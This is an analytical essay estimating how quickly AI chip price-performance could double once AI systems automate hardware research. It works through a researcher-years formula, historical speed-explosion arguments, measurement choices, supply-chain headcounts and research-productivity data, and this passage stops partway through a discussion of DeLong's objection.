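# How long the first doubling of AI chip price-performance could take once AI systems do hardware research

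## The question and the simplest way to answer it

AI chips are processors that specialise in the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip originally used to draw video game images. NVIDIA, the largest seller, describes its GPUs in its fiscal 2026 annual report as parallel processors with tens of thousands of computing cores. This design suits neural networks, which consist largely of multiplications and additions that can be done at the same time. Each of these is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A chip's price-performance is its computing performance divided by its inflation-adjusted price, written FLOP per dollar.

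The price-performance of AI chips, meaning the amount of computation a dollar buys, has recently doubled about every 1.7 years, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. These gains come from people's work, but some forecasters expect AI systems to take over that work, in greater numbers than the chip industry could ever hire. The question here is how long the first doubling would take after that happens, not when it will happen.

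### Who makes chips better

NVIDIA designs chips and sends the design files to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes the chips on silicon wafers in its own factories, known as fabs. In the interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023), Carl Shulman, a researcher who has modelled AI progress for more than a decade, gave Dwarkesh Patel rough estimates of low tens of thousands of people working on AI chips at NVIDIA and more than 70,000 employees in total at TSMC. The TSMC figure includes the people who run the factories, so it overstates the number of researchers.

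These two rely on suppliers that have their own research departments. The Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. MacroPolo, a think tank that mapped the industry, lists ASML as the only source of these machines, which it says cost more than $150 million each and take 18 months to build. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Cadence and Synopsys write chip design software, while ASE and Amkor package and test the finished parts. An advance at any of these firms can increase the computation a dollar buys. Firms also do some of this research together. In 2026, for example, NVIDIA announced a multiyear partnership with SK Hynix on next-generation memory. Counting only the chip designers therefore leaves out a large part of the research labour.

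Computing power can also grow without this research if factories make more chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes the two routes. It uses "chip technology" for the research and design at companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, which yields better chips from the same number of factories. "Chip production" means building more factories and making more chips, and automating it would take robots that can mine materials, construct buildings and operate machinery. Recent growth has come from both. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year. Price-performance grows about 1.5-fold a year, and increased spending accounts for the rest.

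The question concerns chip technology. AI systems in a data centre could in principle do the thinking behind it without robots, so many people expect automation to reach it before it reaches construction sites. The line between the technology and physical production is a little blurred. A better lithography machine starts as research, but somebody has to build it and install it in a fab before it prints anything.

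### Why cheaper computation means more researchers

A human researcher takes decades to raise and train. An AI researcher is a program, and a second copy costs only the computation needed to run it. Shulman put the point to Patel in its plainest form: with twice as many computers, you can run two instances of an AI worker, and they can take on two different design problems. If price-performance doubles and the budget stays the same, the next purchase of chips therefore runs twice as many AI researchers as the last one did. Some of those researchers can work on the next generation of chips. (A company could also spend the extra computation on training a larger and more capable model, and Shulman thinks the gain from that can exceed the gain from more copies.)

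Hardware improvements take effect more slowly than software improvements, because better AI software can run on every chip already in a data centre, whereas a better chip design helps only chips made afterwards. Shulman therefore considers the software loop more disruptive than the hardware loop.

### Dividing the work by the workers

The simplest estimate treats a doubling as a fixed pile of work. Let R be the researcher-years per doubling, that is, the years of labour by qualified human researchers, across the whole chip supply chain, that one doubling of price-performance takes. Let N be the number of AI worker-equivalents, meaning the number of human researchers whose output the AI systems assigned to the job could match. Then

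time = R / N

As an invented example, suppose that a doubling requires 340,000 researcher-years (200,000 people working for 1.7 years) and that the AI systems can do the work of 10 million researchers. The doubling would then take 0.034 years, or about 12 days. If the 200,000 human researchers worked alongside the AI systems, they would shorten this by only a few hours.

N measures the AI systems' work by the equivalent human output, not by the number of running programs, so it already includes any advantage they get from working through the night or thinking faster than people. It is easy to multiply by those advantages again by mistake.

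The 12-day figure covers only thinking time, for a workforce that divides its labour perfectly, so it is not a forecast. A fab still has to run test wafers, and a finished design takes months at least to manufacture before anyone can buy the chip. Ten million researchers would also get in one another's way or wait for the same experiment. The following sections estimate R and N, then correct the quotient for these effects. The uncorrected figure is still useful because it shows how large the corrections must be to matter. If thinking would take 12 days and manufacturing takes most of a year, an error of a factor of three in R or N barely changes the answer.

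### Early versions of the argument

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of inductive inference, published this reasoning in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). The cost of computing was then halving about every four years, and he assumed that the speed of this progress was proportional to the size of the community of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the community would be twice as large and the halving time would fall from four years to two. This is R / N with the humans included in N. A doubling takes four years of the original community's work, so a community twice the size needs two years.

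Solomonoff then let the community grow. Write c for its size, with the human community as 1, x for the computing power a dollar buys, and g for the yearly spending on AI researchers (Solomonoff's own letter for it was R, which here means something else). Two equations carry the model:

dc/dt = g·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In the first equation, the community grows each year by the amount that year's spending buys. In the second, the growth rate of price-performance is proportional to the size of the community, with A set at 0.1733 so that a community of size 1 doubles x in four years. Together, the equations imply that c becomes infinite at a finite date. Solomonoff calculated that this would take about 11 years with g at 0.1, which means spending each year a tenth of what it would cost to match the human community at the start. It would take 4.6 years with ten times that spending and 21.5 years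 with a tenth of it.

Most later attention has gone to the infinity, but it is little help in estimating the first doubling. In the middle case, Solomonoff's equations give about 3.3 years for the first doubling, compared with four years without AI, and about 2.3 years for the second. Progress speeds up slowly at first because the AI workforce starts at zero and has to be bought year by year. The example above gives 12 days because it starts with an AI workforce fifty times the size of the human one. Much of the disagreement over how sudden the change would be is about this starting ratio of AI to human workers.

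Eliezer Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion from the speed of the researchers instead of their number. In a message to a mailing list, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, Yudkowsky (1996) started from the observation that computer power doubles every two years and restated it as every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the researchers experience them. If the researchers are themselves programs, faster chips give them more subjective time per calendar year. Here too, the first doubling after they match humans takes the usual two years, because they begin at human speed and, by implication, in human numbers. The next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the series adds up to four years. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this the speed explosion, as distinct from an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs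 a more intelligent one. Chalmers credits Solomonoff with setting out the speed argument in 1985 and notes that Solomonoff also discussed a "population explosion", a rapid growth in the number of AI researchers.

Objections arrived within a day. The economist Robin Hanson (1996) replied that computer power is not the same as smartness and that the step from calendar years to subjective years needed a more detailed argument. In the message Yudkowsky was answering, Hanson had already raised a harder objection, that each improvement might be so much more difficult than the last that even smarter designers would take longer to make it. Another member of the list, Eugene Leitl (1996), disputed the premise, arguing that chips were nearing saturation and that memory bandwidth was hardly rising. Leitl was wrong about saturation, since price-performance is still doubling thirty years later, but memory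 remains one of the scarce parts of an AI chip.

Less than two weeks later, Yudkowsky (1996) gave an 18-month version of the argument in a letter, *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, but called the reasoning "totally implausible", too optimistic in one way and too pessimistic in another. By the time Chalmers wrote, Yudkowsky had marked the essay that set out the argument as obsolete.

Yudkowsky (2008) also gives the clearest list of the argument's assumptions. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he imagined Intel's engineers running as software on Intel's own chips. For the argument to hold, robots would have to give the engineers hands and sensors that sped up along with their thoughts, the people who buy chips and pay for factories would have to be running on the same chips, and physical limits would have to be far away. If hands and sensors were the limiting factor, their rate of improvement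 would set the pace, and faster thinking would add little. Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic and offered it only to illustrate the mathematics of a strong feedback loop.

Yudkowsky remarked in that essay that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years, but the formula R / N assumes that they can. In an afterthought to the 1985 paper, Solomonoff suspected that a machine with n times the capacity of one human would do far more than n times the science, because its parts could share ideas in full detail, while human colleagues can only talk. Both remarks are guesses. Yudkowsky's implies that the doubling would take longer than R / N, while Solomonoff's implies that it would take less time, and there is no evidence for the formula's position between them.

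Solomonoff and Yudkowsky also left out two things that affect R. Their models assume that every doubling takes the same amount of research, but the chip industry has needed more and more researchers to keep up its pace. Solomonoff also counted only the several thousand scientists and engineers who advance computer science. Including people at fabs, equipment makers and memory firms makes the count far higher, which raises R.

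### First and later doublings, partial and full automation

R / N describes only the first doubling, with R and N held at their starting values. After that, N rises once companies have bought the cheaper chips, and R rises as the easier improvements run out. The second doubling is faster than the first if N grows more quickly than R, and forecasters who argue over an "explosion" are mostly arguing about whether it will. The first doubling does not depend on this. As Forethought points out, automating a research field produces an initial speed-up whatever happens next, and progress may slow down again if the feedback is weak. A very short first doubling could therefore be followed by a long plateau.

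The formula also assumes full automation, in which AI systems do every research task. Under partial automation, people still do some of the tasks, and those tasks can determine how long the doubling takes. With the same invented numbers, suppose that AI systems can do nine tenths of the work and the last tenth needs humans. That tenth is 34,000 researcher-years, which would take 200,000 people about 62 days even if all of them switched to it at once. The AI systems would finish their share in 11 days, but the doubling would take five times as long as under full automation because it also depends on the human work.

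Partial automation can still matter a great deal well before that point. Shulman told Patel to watch for the moment when AI contributes about as much as the human researchers, raising their productivity by 50 or 100%, and said that AI systems with obvious weaknesses could get there by doing cheap tasks in enormous quantity. A 0.1% gain, which Shulman guesses is what the fax machine added to office work, would not be enough. This makes it hard to choose a starting point for the first doubling. If AI systems take over hardware research one task at a time, the human-only doubling time of 1.7 years will already have shortened before the last task is automated, and the first doubling after full automation will follow several that were partly the work of AI. An estimate therefore has to state which moment it counts from. The 12-day estimate counts from full automation, with all 10 million worker-equivalents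 already running.

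## Deciding what counts as a doubling

The 12-day example defines when the doubling starts but not when it ends. "A dollar buys twice as much computation" doesn't specify which chip, whose price or what kind of arithmetic. These choices can change the length of the same doubling by a year or more, so anyone estimating it has to make them before counting researchers.

### The baseline of 1.7 years

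The best data on the recent trend come from Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, which covers 24 chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it adds up the performance of every chip sold and divides by everything the buyers paid:

price-performance = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

The result is an average weighted by spending, so a chip that accounts for half of spending gets half the weight and a chip nobody buys gets none. Prices are in 2025 dollars. Performance is the peak speed on the chip's specification sheet multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so one 16-bit operation counts as much as two 8-bit ones.

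On this measure, a dollar bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. A constant-growth curve fitted to the twelve quarters rises 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. That growth rate gives a doubling time of 1.7 years, with a corresponding interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. The 1.7 years is the baseline doubling time, B, which is how long the industry takes to double price-performance without the extra AI labour.

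Actual growth has been much less smooth than the curve. Price-performance grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, while most of the money went to NVIDIA's H100 and H200. It then grew at a rate of roughly one doubling a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell. The measured doubling time therefore depends heavily on the starting date. In the quarterly averages implied by Epoch AI's table, price-performance took nine quarters to double from the first quarter of 2023, but only four from the third quarter of 2024.

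The confidence interval does not really capture this problem, because it comes from resampling the same twelve quarters, which include one very large generational jump. A longer comparison gives some reassurance. The GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of NVIDIA's P100 from 2016, or a doubling every 1.8 years.

Epoch AI had earlier fitted a trend to 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021 and found a doubling time of 2.46 years. It was 2.07 years for GPUs common in machine learning research and 2.95 years for the best-value GPU of each month. Epoch settled on about 2.5 years and called anything below two years implausible. But that study gave every GPU model equal weight and counted only 32-bit arithmetic, so part of the difference from 1.7 years comes from what the two studies measured. Epoch also warned that the faster machine learning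 figure might reflect laboratories spending more on top GPUs rather than faster improvement in the GPUs themselves. This concern is stronger for an average weighted by spending.

### Which arithmetic to count

Neural networks tolerate imprecise numbers, so designers have added circuits that work on shorter numbers, first 16 bits, then 8, then 4. The measured improvement between chips depends heavily on which length is used. The table below compares the GB300 with the H100, which sold for about $26,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's figures imply that the GB300 costs about 1.6 times as much, so the last column divides the performance gain by that ratio.

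| What is counted | GB300 relative to H100, per chip | GB300 relative to H100, per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit operations | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 16-bit operations | 2.5 | 1.55 |
| Bit-operations in the chip's best format | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Modelled capacity to serve AI agents | 25 | 15 |

The speeds in the top two rows come from Epoch AI's list of machine learning hardware. A dollar spent on a GB300 buys less 32-bit speed, the measure used in the older study, than a dollar spent on an H100. The bit-operations row shows the measure used for B. Multiplying speed by the number of bits is meant to stop a chip from gaining just by using shorter numbers, but the GB300 still gains because its 4-bit speed is six times its 16-bit speed, rather than four times. According to SemiAnalysis' specification page *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, the chip has the same 8-bit and 16-bit speeds as the GB200 before it, and only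 the 4-bit speed and the memory improved.

B depends on this choice. If the GB300 is rated at its 16-bit speed, the same fitting method gives growth of 40% a year and a doubling time of about two years instead of 1.7.

The bottom row of the table is an estimate of delivered performance. A chip reaches its peak speed only when data arrive fast enough to keep its circuits busy. In Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, computing speed doubles every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth take about four. A language model rereads its weights, the numbers it learned in training, each time it produces another fragment of text, so memory often limits its speed. NVIDIA's H200 has the same peak FLOP/s as the H100 but more and faster memory. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing, puts the H200's throughput on a 70-billion-parameter model at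 up to 1.9 times the H100's. The data behind B combine the two chips and use the H100's specifications, so they don't include this gain.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that captures such effects by including memory and the links between chips. It estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once when each request carries about 262,000 tokens (word fragments) of earlier context. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the GB300 scores roughly 25 times as high as the H100 on this index, though its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. The same chip scores 1.9 times higher when NVIDIA links it in groups of 72 instead of eight.

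These numbers are closer to what matters for running AI researchers, but they are a poor measure of a doubling. The index is a calculation, and a test with the model Kimi K3 reached only about half the predicted throughput, according to the Russian report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Delivered performance also varies widely with the workload. For the step from the GB300 to Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's next platform, the index gives a factor of about 2.2. In the industry benchmark MLPerf, a 72-chip Vera Rubin system was 95% faster than the GB300, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). NVIDIA itself claims up to 30 times the agentic throughput per dollar in *More Performance From Every Byte* (Elmeleegy, 2026). That figure is per dollar and the others are per chip, but the gap is probably due more to the figure being a maximum. For the previous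 step, from the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) to Blackwell racks, a SemiWiki digest of a benchmark report puts the gain in tokens per dollar at anywhere from 9.7 to 65 times, depending on how quickly users want their answers.

Measures of chip price-performance can also include software gains. The Decoder reported that in an earlier MLPerf round, NVIDIA doubled its throughput on the same hardware by improving software. The problem is worse for measures based on what the AI can do. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, halving every four or five months. That figure is useful to buyers of AI services, but it combines better chips with better models and changes in the market, and most of the fall did not come from chip research.

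Peak bit-operations per dollar, though crude, is the better measure for this estimate because it excludes software and has a trend from which to calculate B. It would be a mistake to switch measures partway through, for instance by taking a doubling time of 1.7 years from peak speeds and then counting a 15-fold gain in agent capacity as nearly four doublings.

### Doublings without research

Chip prices are also hard to compare. When an outside customer buys an NVIDIA chip, the price includes NVIDIA's profit. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturing partners, which is much closer to the cost of production. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI estimates that price by adding the margin of Broadcom, which supplies the chips, to the cost of the parts.

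Google's TPU v6e has slightly lower peak 16-bit speed than an H100, but its implied price is about $4,100, compared with $26,000 for the H100. Some of the price gap reflects differences in memory and networking, which peak speed doesn't measure. Even so, average price-performance can rise a lot when buyers shift spending between sellers.

Average price-performance can rise without new hardware research if buyers switch to better-value existing chips. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent $60 billion on chips with an average price-performance of 2.33, on a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1. NVIDIA's H100, GB200 and GB300 accounted for $48 billion of that spending and averaged 2.13, while the TPU v6e, which had been in the sales figures since the third quarter of 2024, scored 5.88. If buyers had put half of the NVIDIA money into TPU v6e chips at Google's price, the overall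 average would have risen 65% to 3.83, or about seven tenths of a doubling. At the recent trend, the industry needs about a year and a quarter to achieve that gain.

A cut in margins could raise the average just as much. If NVIDIA's chips had sold for half the price that quarter and purchases had stayed the same, the same computing power would have cost $36 billion instead of $60 billion, and the average would have risen to 3.88. A seller with a gross margin of 70% spends 30% of the price on making its chips, so it could halve its prices and still sell above cost. A shortage that pushed prices up would lower the average and hide real progress.

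The data already contain smaller distortions of this kind. In early 2025 more than a tenth of the spending went to NVIDIA's H20, a slower chip for the Chinese market that scores only 0.32. Without it, that quarter's average would have been 9% higher. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Counted at Google's procurement prices, these shipments raise the average sharply. But Google and Broadcom have also begun selling TPUs to outside customers, and the same chips will look like worse value once the data include those sales at market prices.

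When estimating what AI researchers could achieve, it makes sense to hold margins and the mix of sellers fixed. Lower margins benefit buyers, but R / N can't predict any effect that more researchers would have on margins.

### When the clock stops

Even with a fixed measure of price-performance, the doubling could count as complete when the first chip at twice the baseline goes on sale, when the average for new purchases reaches twice its starting level, or when the average for all installed chips does.

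If a doubling is counted when the first chip to achieve it goes on sale, that chip has to be compared with one sold on the same terms, such as one NVIDIA chip with another. The TPU v6e already offers 2.5 times the average price-performance of new purchases, so a rule that accepted any chip at twice the average would count the doubling as already complete. "On sale" should also mean on sale in volume. Epoch AI dates the release of the B200, a Blackwell chip, to March 2024, but the sales figures include no Blackwell chips until the last quarter of that year.

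The Blackwell transition shows how much the doubling time can depend on the stopping point. Suppose we start counting in the third quarter of 2024, when the H100 scored 0.90 and accounted for most spending. The GB200 arrived one quarter later with a score of 1.72, just short of double. The GB300 scored well over double in the second quarter of 2025, three quarters after the start, and the average of new purchases doubled one quarter after that. By the end of 2025, the installed average had risen only 1.7 times, from 0.96 to 1.61, assuming every chip in the sales figures since 2023 was still running.

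The installed average lags because, as Shulman told Patel, better designs don't improve chips already in use. At the end of 2025, the installed average was about equal to the average for new purchases three quarters earlier. The lag is short because the industry is growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, which would make two thirds of it less than a year old. With flat spending, old chips would hold the average down for much longer. According to the think tank IFP, past chip generations have stayed in use for training frontier models for roughly four years.

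The baseline should include designs that have passed tape-out, when a finished design goes to the fab, even if the chips haven't been released. Otherwise, if AI systems took over hardware research a month before NVIDIA released a generation that human engineers had designed, the first doubling might arrive in a month without any contribution from the AI systems.

For this estimate, the first doubling is best defined as complete when a chip goes on sale in volume with twice the peak bit-operations per inflation-adjusted dollar of the same seller's best design at the start, with the seller's margin unchanged. Research influences this endpoint most directly. The average for new purchases also depends on how many of the new chips the fabs can make and how fast customers switch to them, and the average for installed chips depends on how many old chips are still running. Shulman expects that a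 very large AI workforce would quickly find the design gains available on TSMC's existing manufacturing processes, and those gains would appear first in a single new chip.

B still applies under this definition, even though it comes from the average of new purchases. As long as buyers adopt new chips after a fairly steady delay, the price-performance of the best chip and of the average purchase doubles at the same rate. This definition does, however, record a doubling before its effects arrive. Companies gain the extra AI researchers that cheaper computation makes possible only after they have bought and switched on the new chips. In the Blackwell case, the average purchase took another quarter to double, and the installed average took at least two more.

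## Estimating the researcher-years a doubling requires

Companies don't report how much labour a doubling of price-performance takes, so R has to come from quantities they do report. The usual route is to estimate H, the number of people whose research now drives AI chip price-performance, and multiply it by the baseline doubling time:

R = H × B

B could be wrong by about a third. H is much less certain, because chip companies publish staff numbers and budgets for the whole firm, and nearly every firm in the supply chain also works on products unrelated to AI. One can estimate H by counting researchers or by dividing total research budgets by the cost of a researcher. The two estimates can differ by a factor of three or more, mostly because research budgets also pay for equipment.

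### Counting researchers

NVIDIA is the easiest case. It had about 42,000 employees in January 2026, and 31,000 of them worked in research and development, according to *Business*, the opening part of its annual report. The 31,000 is too high for this estimate because more than half of NVIDIA's engineers work on software, and peak bit-operations per dollar excludes software gains. Halving it leaves about 15,500 people, including some who design networking equipment, gaming cards and chips for cars.

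TSMC's researchers are harder to count because the workforce table in *Business Activities*, a chapter of its 2025 annual report, groups employees by job grade. Of TSMC's 90,557 employees, 44,690 are "professionals" and 9,582 are managers. The rest are technicians, assistant engineers and clerks. The table therefore shows only that the number of researchers is probably well below 54,000, the approximate total of professionals and managers.

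TSMC divides its research into central R&D, which develops new process nodes and packaging, and fab R&D, which improves the processes that its factories already run. Fab R&D belongs in the estimate because raising the yield, meaning the share of chips on a wafer that work, lowers the cost of every working chip and so raises FLOP per dollar. People well outside the research department also make such improvements. According to TSMC's 2025 sustainability report, employees registered 154,596 trade secrets with the company that year, or 1.7 per employee. (The company sets a yearly target for registrations, so the figure reflects participation more than results.) If a quarter of TSMC's managers and professionals do research, the company has about 14,000 researchers.

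ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 puts its total staff at more than 44,000 full-time equivalents. If a third of them do research, that is about 15,000 people.

The rest of the chain consists of AMD and Broadcom, which design chips; the other large equipment makers, mainly Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA; the design-software firms Cadence and Synopsys; and the memory makers SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The estimate below includes all these companies, using round assumptions for their staff and budgets.

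### Deciding whose work to credit

The whole chain then has about 185,000 researchers, but many of them work on phones, cars or business software. One way to divide their time is by sales. AI accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025, according to DIGITIMES, so this method might attribute 18% of TSMC's research to AI chips.

That is probably too little, because the same research can benefit many customers. TSMC's 5-nanometre process went into phones before it went into AI chips, and an AI chip on that process needs all the research behind it, even if phone makers buy most of the wafers. Crediting all of TSMC's research would be too much, though, because the 305 process technologies it offered in 2025 included some for display drivers, image sensors and car radar.

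Patents offer a compromise. In TSMC's breakdown of its US patent applications, 43% concern logic (the circuits that compute) and 14% concern packaging, which joins several chips and their memory into one unit. Both matter to AI chips, and together they make up 57%. This figure is rough, because it includes some logic patents that don't matter to AI chips and leaves out some patents that do, in categories such as circuits and equipment.

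The table applies these shares. A tilde marks an assumption.

| Firms | Research staff | Research budget, $ billion | Share credited to AI chips | Staff credited | Budget credited, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 31,000 | 18.6 | 50% | 15,500 | 9.3 |
| TSMC | ~14,000 | 7.9 | 57% | 8,000 | 4.5 |
| ASML | ~15,000 | 5.3 | ~50% | 7,500 | 2.7 |
| AMD and Broadcom | ~40,000 | ~19 | ~25% | 10,000 | 4.8 |
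| Other equipment makers | ~25,000 | ~9 | ~50% | 12,500 | 4.5 |
| Design software | ~20,000 | ~4 | ~50% | 10,000 | 2.0 |
| Memory makers | ~40,000 | ~18 | ~30% | 12,000 | 5.4 |
| Total | 185,000 | 82 | | 75,500 | 33 |

The headcount method therefore gives an H of about 75,000. It leaves out the chip teams at Google, Amazon and Huawei, chemical and wafer suppliers, and university laboratories, so the true number is probably higher.

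Another approach is to ask which kinds of research produced the gains. The 37-fold gain per dollar from NVIDIA's P100 to the GB300 amounts to 5.2 doublings. The P100 was made on a 16-nanometre process and the GB300 on a version of the 5-nanometre one. By TSMC's comparison of die sizes, the same circuit takes up 3.1 times as much area on the older process, a difference worth 1.65 doublings. Newer wafers also cost more, so smaller transistors account for at most a third of the gain per dollar. The GB300's extra speed at 4 bits adds 0.6 of a doubling. The remaining three doublings came from everything else, including circuits specialised for neural networks, packaging, higher power and changes in price.

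The most recent doubling depended even less on new transistors. NVIDIA's H100 and GB300 both use versions of the 5-nanometre process, yet the GB300 offers 2.3 times the bit-operations per dollar. About half of that gain, measured in doublings, comes from the 4-bit circuits. The rest comes from design, price and packaging, including a TSMC technique that entered volume production in 2024 and joins larger groups of chips.

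H for the whole chain is a better match for B than a smaller count, because B is the pace that the whole chain has kept up. One doubling may need only the chip designers and a few packaging engineers, perhaps 30,000 people, and Shulman's expectation of quick design gains rests on the same idea. But designers can't repeat the step to 4-bit numbers many times, since there are only so many bits to remove, and the next chips will need the processes that TSMC's researchers are working on now.

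### Dividing budgets by the cost of a researcher

Research budgets are easier to find than research headcounts. NVIDIA spent about $18.6 billion on research in fiscal 2026, based on revenue of $215.9 billion (NVIDIA, 2026) and the 8.6% research share reported in *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements*. TSMC spent $7.9 billion in 2025. ASML spent €4.7 billion (about $5.3 billion) on research into EUV machines, older kinds of lithography, and wafer inspection tools, according to its *Financial performance*.

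The hard part of converting research spending into researcher-years is choosing the number to divide by. The standard method, from the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), divides spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is called the effective number of researchers, meaning the number the money could have hired. The blog Nintil, which reworked the paper's data, gives that income as $48,450 in 1995 and $92,898 in 2015. If it kept growing at the same 3.3% a year, it reached about $129,000 in 2025. TSMC's average pay and benefits were close to that, about $136,000 per employee worldwide, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*.

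Dividing the $33 billion in the table by $129,000 gives about 257,000 effective researchers, more than three times the headcount. Most of the difference comes from spending on equipment. TSMC's research budget would pay for 58,000 people at the company's average rate, more than all its managers and professionals combined. ASML's would pay for about 41,000 people at $129,000 each, nearly its entire staff. Much of the money evidently goes to non-salary costs such as test wafers, materials and machine time. NVIDIA spends about $600,000 per research employee, which must cover a lot of computing as well as high pay.

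Bloom and colleagues deliberately convert all research spending, including equipment, into a number of researchers by dividing it by wages. They are testing whether a constant number of researchers can produce constant exponential growth, so they need to express all research inputs in one unit. In an economy with a fixed population that always spends the same share of its income on research, the research budget buys more goods each year as the economy grows richer, but it doesn't buy more people, because wages rise too. Correcting the budget only for inflation would make research effort appear to rise and research productivity appear to fall, even if good ideas came as easily as ever. Dividing by wages avoids this error. It also gives less weight to less talented researchers, as long as they earn less.

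For R / N, however, it is more consistent to divide by what a person costs and leave the equipment to the later allowance for physical steps. An AI worker can replace a researcher but not a test wafer. If H counts wafers as people, the formula assumes that extra thinking can replace them dollar for dollar, and the later allowance would then count part of the same obstacle again.

The budget doesn't show how much is spent on people. Suppose a skilled researcher costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, which is between TSMC's average and the cost of an American chip designer. If the whole credited budget went on such researchers, H would be about 133,000. That is an overestimate, because some of the money buys equipment. At NVIDIA's $600,000 per researcher, which includes equipment, H would be 55,000. The headcount of 75,000 lies between these figures, which is some reassurance, but the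 two methods aren't independent, because they use the same assumed shares.

### How the labour has grown

H applies to a single point in time, but the labour behind a doubling has been rising for half a century. The main evidence comes from Bloom and colleagues. They used Moore's law in its original form, in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This is a steady growth rate of 35% a year compounded continuously, or 41% compounded annually. To estimate the labour, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 semiconductor equipment makers worldwide and divided it by wages, as described above.

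Effective research rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the growth rate of transistor counts hardly changed. The economists therefore calculate that research productivity, the growth obtained per researcher, fell by a factor of 18. It fell 6.8% a year, halving every 10.3 years.

The size of the rise depends on how much of each firm's budget counts as work on Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues' narrow count weights each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. For Intel, this share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010, so the count excludes most of Intel's later spending, and the total rises only 8-fold. Their broad count includes everything that specialist chip firms spend, and uses patents only to estimate how much conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung spend on semiconductors. When they also halve the weight of the conglomerates and of newer firms that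 concentrate on memory or on chips for televisions and cars, the rise is 26-fold.

Intel's research effort alone rose 347-fold, but mainly because Intel grew from a small company into a large one. It accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. Bloom and colleagues included firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor, because leaving them out would understate the early research effort and so exaggerate its growth.

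### From labour growth to returns

These figures yield r, the number of doublings of output per doubling of cumulative research effort. Bloom and colleagues write the growth of the technology level A as

(dA/dt) / A = α · A^(−β) · S

where S is the number of effective researchers, α is a constant and β measures how quickly research gets harder as the technology advances. For growth to stay constant, S has to rise just fast enough to cancel the fall in A^(−β), which means that S must grow β times as fast as A. With S growing at 6.8% a year and A at 35%, β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2.

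r is the inverse of β:

r = 35 / 6.8 ≈ 5

Counting doublings gives the same answer. When effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort grows at that rate too, so at 6.8% a year it doubles every 10.3 years. Transistor counts double five times in that period. Because effort grew 6.8% a year, each two-year doubling needed about 15% more labour than the one before.

| Whose research counts | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | r | Extra labour per doubling |
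|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 | 10% |
| Narrow, conglomerates at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 | 12% |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 | 15% |
| Broad, conglomerates at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 | 16% |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 | 31% |

An r of 5 is high compared with the American economy as a whole, for which Bloom and colleagues find a β above 3, or an r of about 0.3. Research productivity in chips has fallen quickly because research effort has grown so fast, not because returns diminish unusually sharply. If r stays near 5, cheaper computation adds AI researchers much faster than the problems get harder, which is the main argument for expecting progress to accelerate.

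In the baseline figures, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. Bloom and colleagues also check a parallelisation penalty of λ = 3/4, but they argue that the penalty is milder when a workforce grows gradually, as the chip industry's did. That argument would not apply to an AI workforce that appeared within months.

The estimate also misses spillovers from other fields. An idea from another branch of materials science may improve chips without appearing in any chip firm's budget. Bloom and colleagues point out that spillovers would make research look more productive, so they can't explain the decline in research productivity. But spillovers matter for R, because they mean a doubling takes some labour that no count of chip researchers includes.

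### The objection that a high base makes a doubling bigger

In *Must-Read*, the economist DeLong (2017) found it odd to treat exponential growth as the natural baseline. DeLong counted 25 doublings in chip density since the early 1970s, a 32-million-fold increase. An early draft of the study put the rise in researchers at 25-fold, and DeLong asked why anyone should be surprised that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density takes 25 times as many people as the first doubling did.

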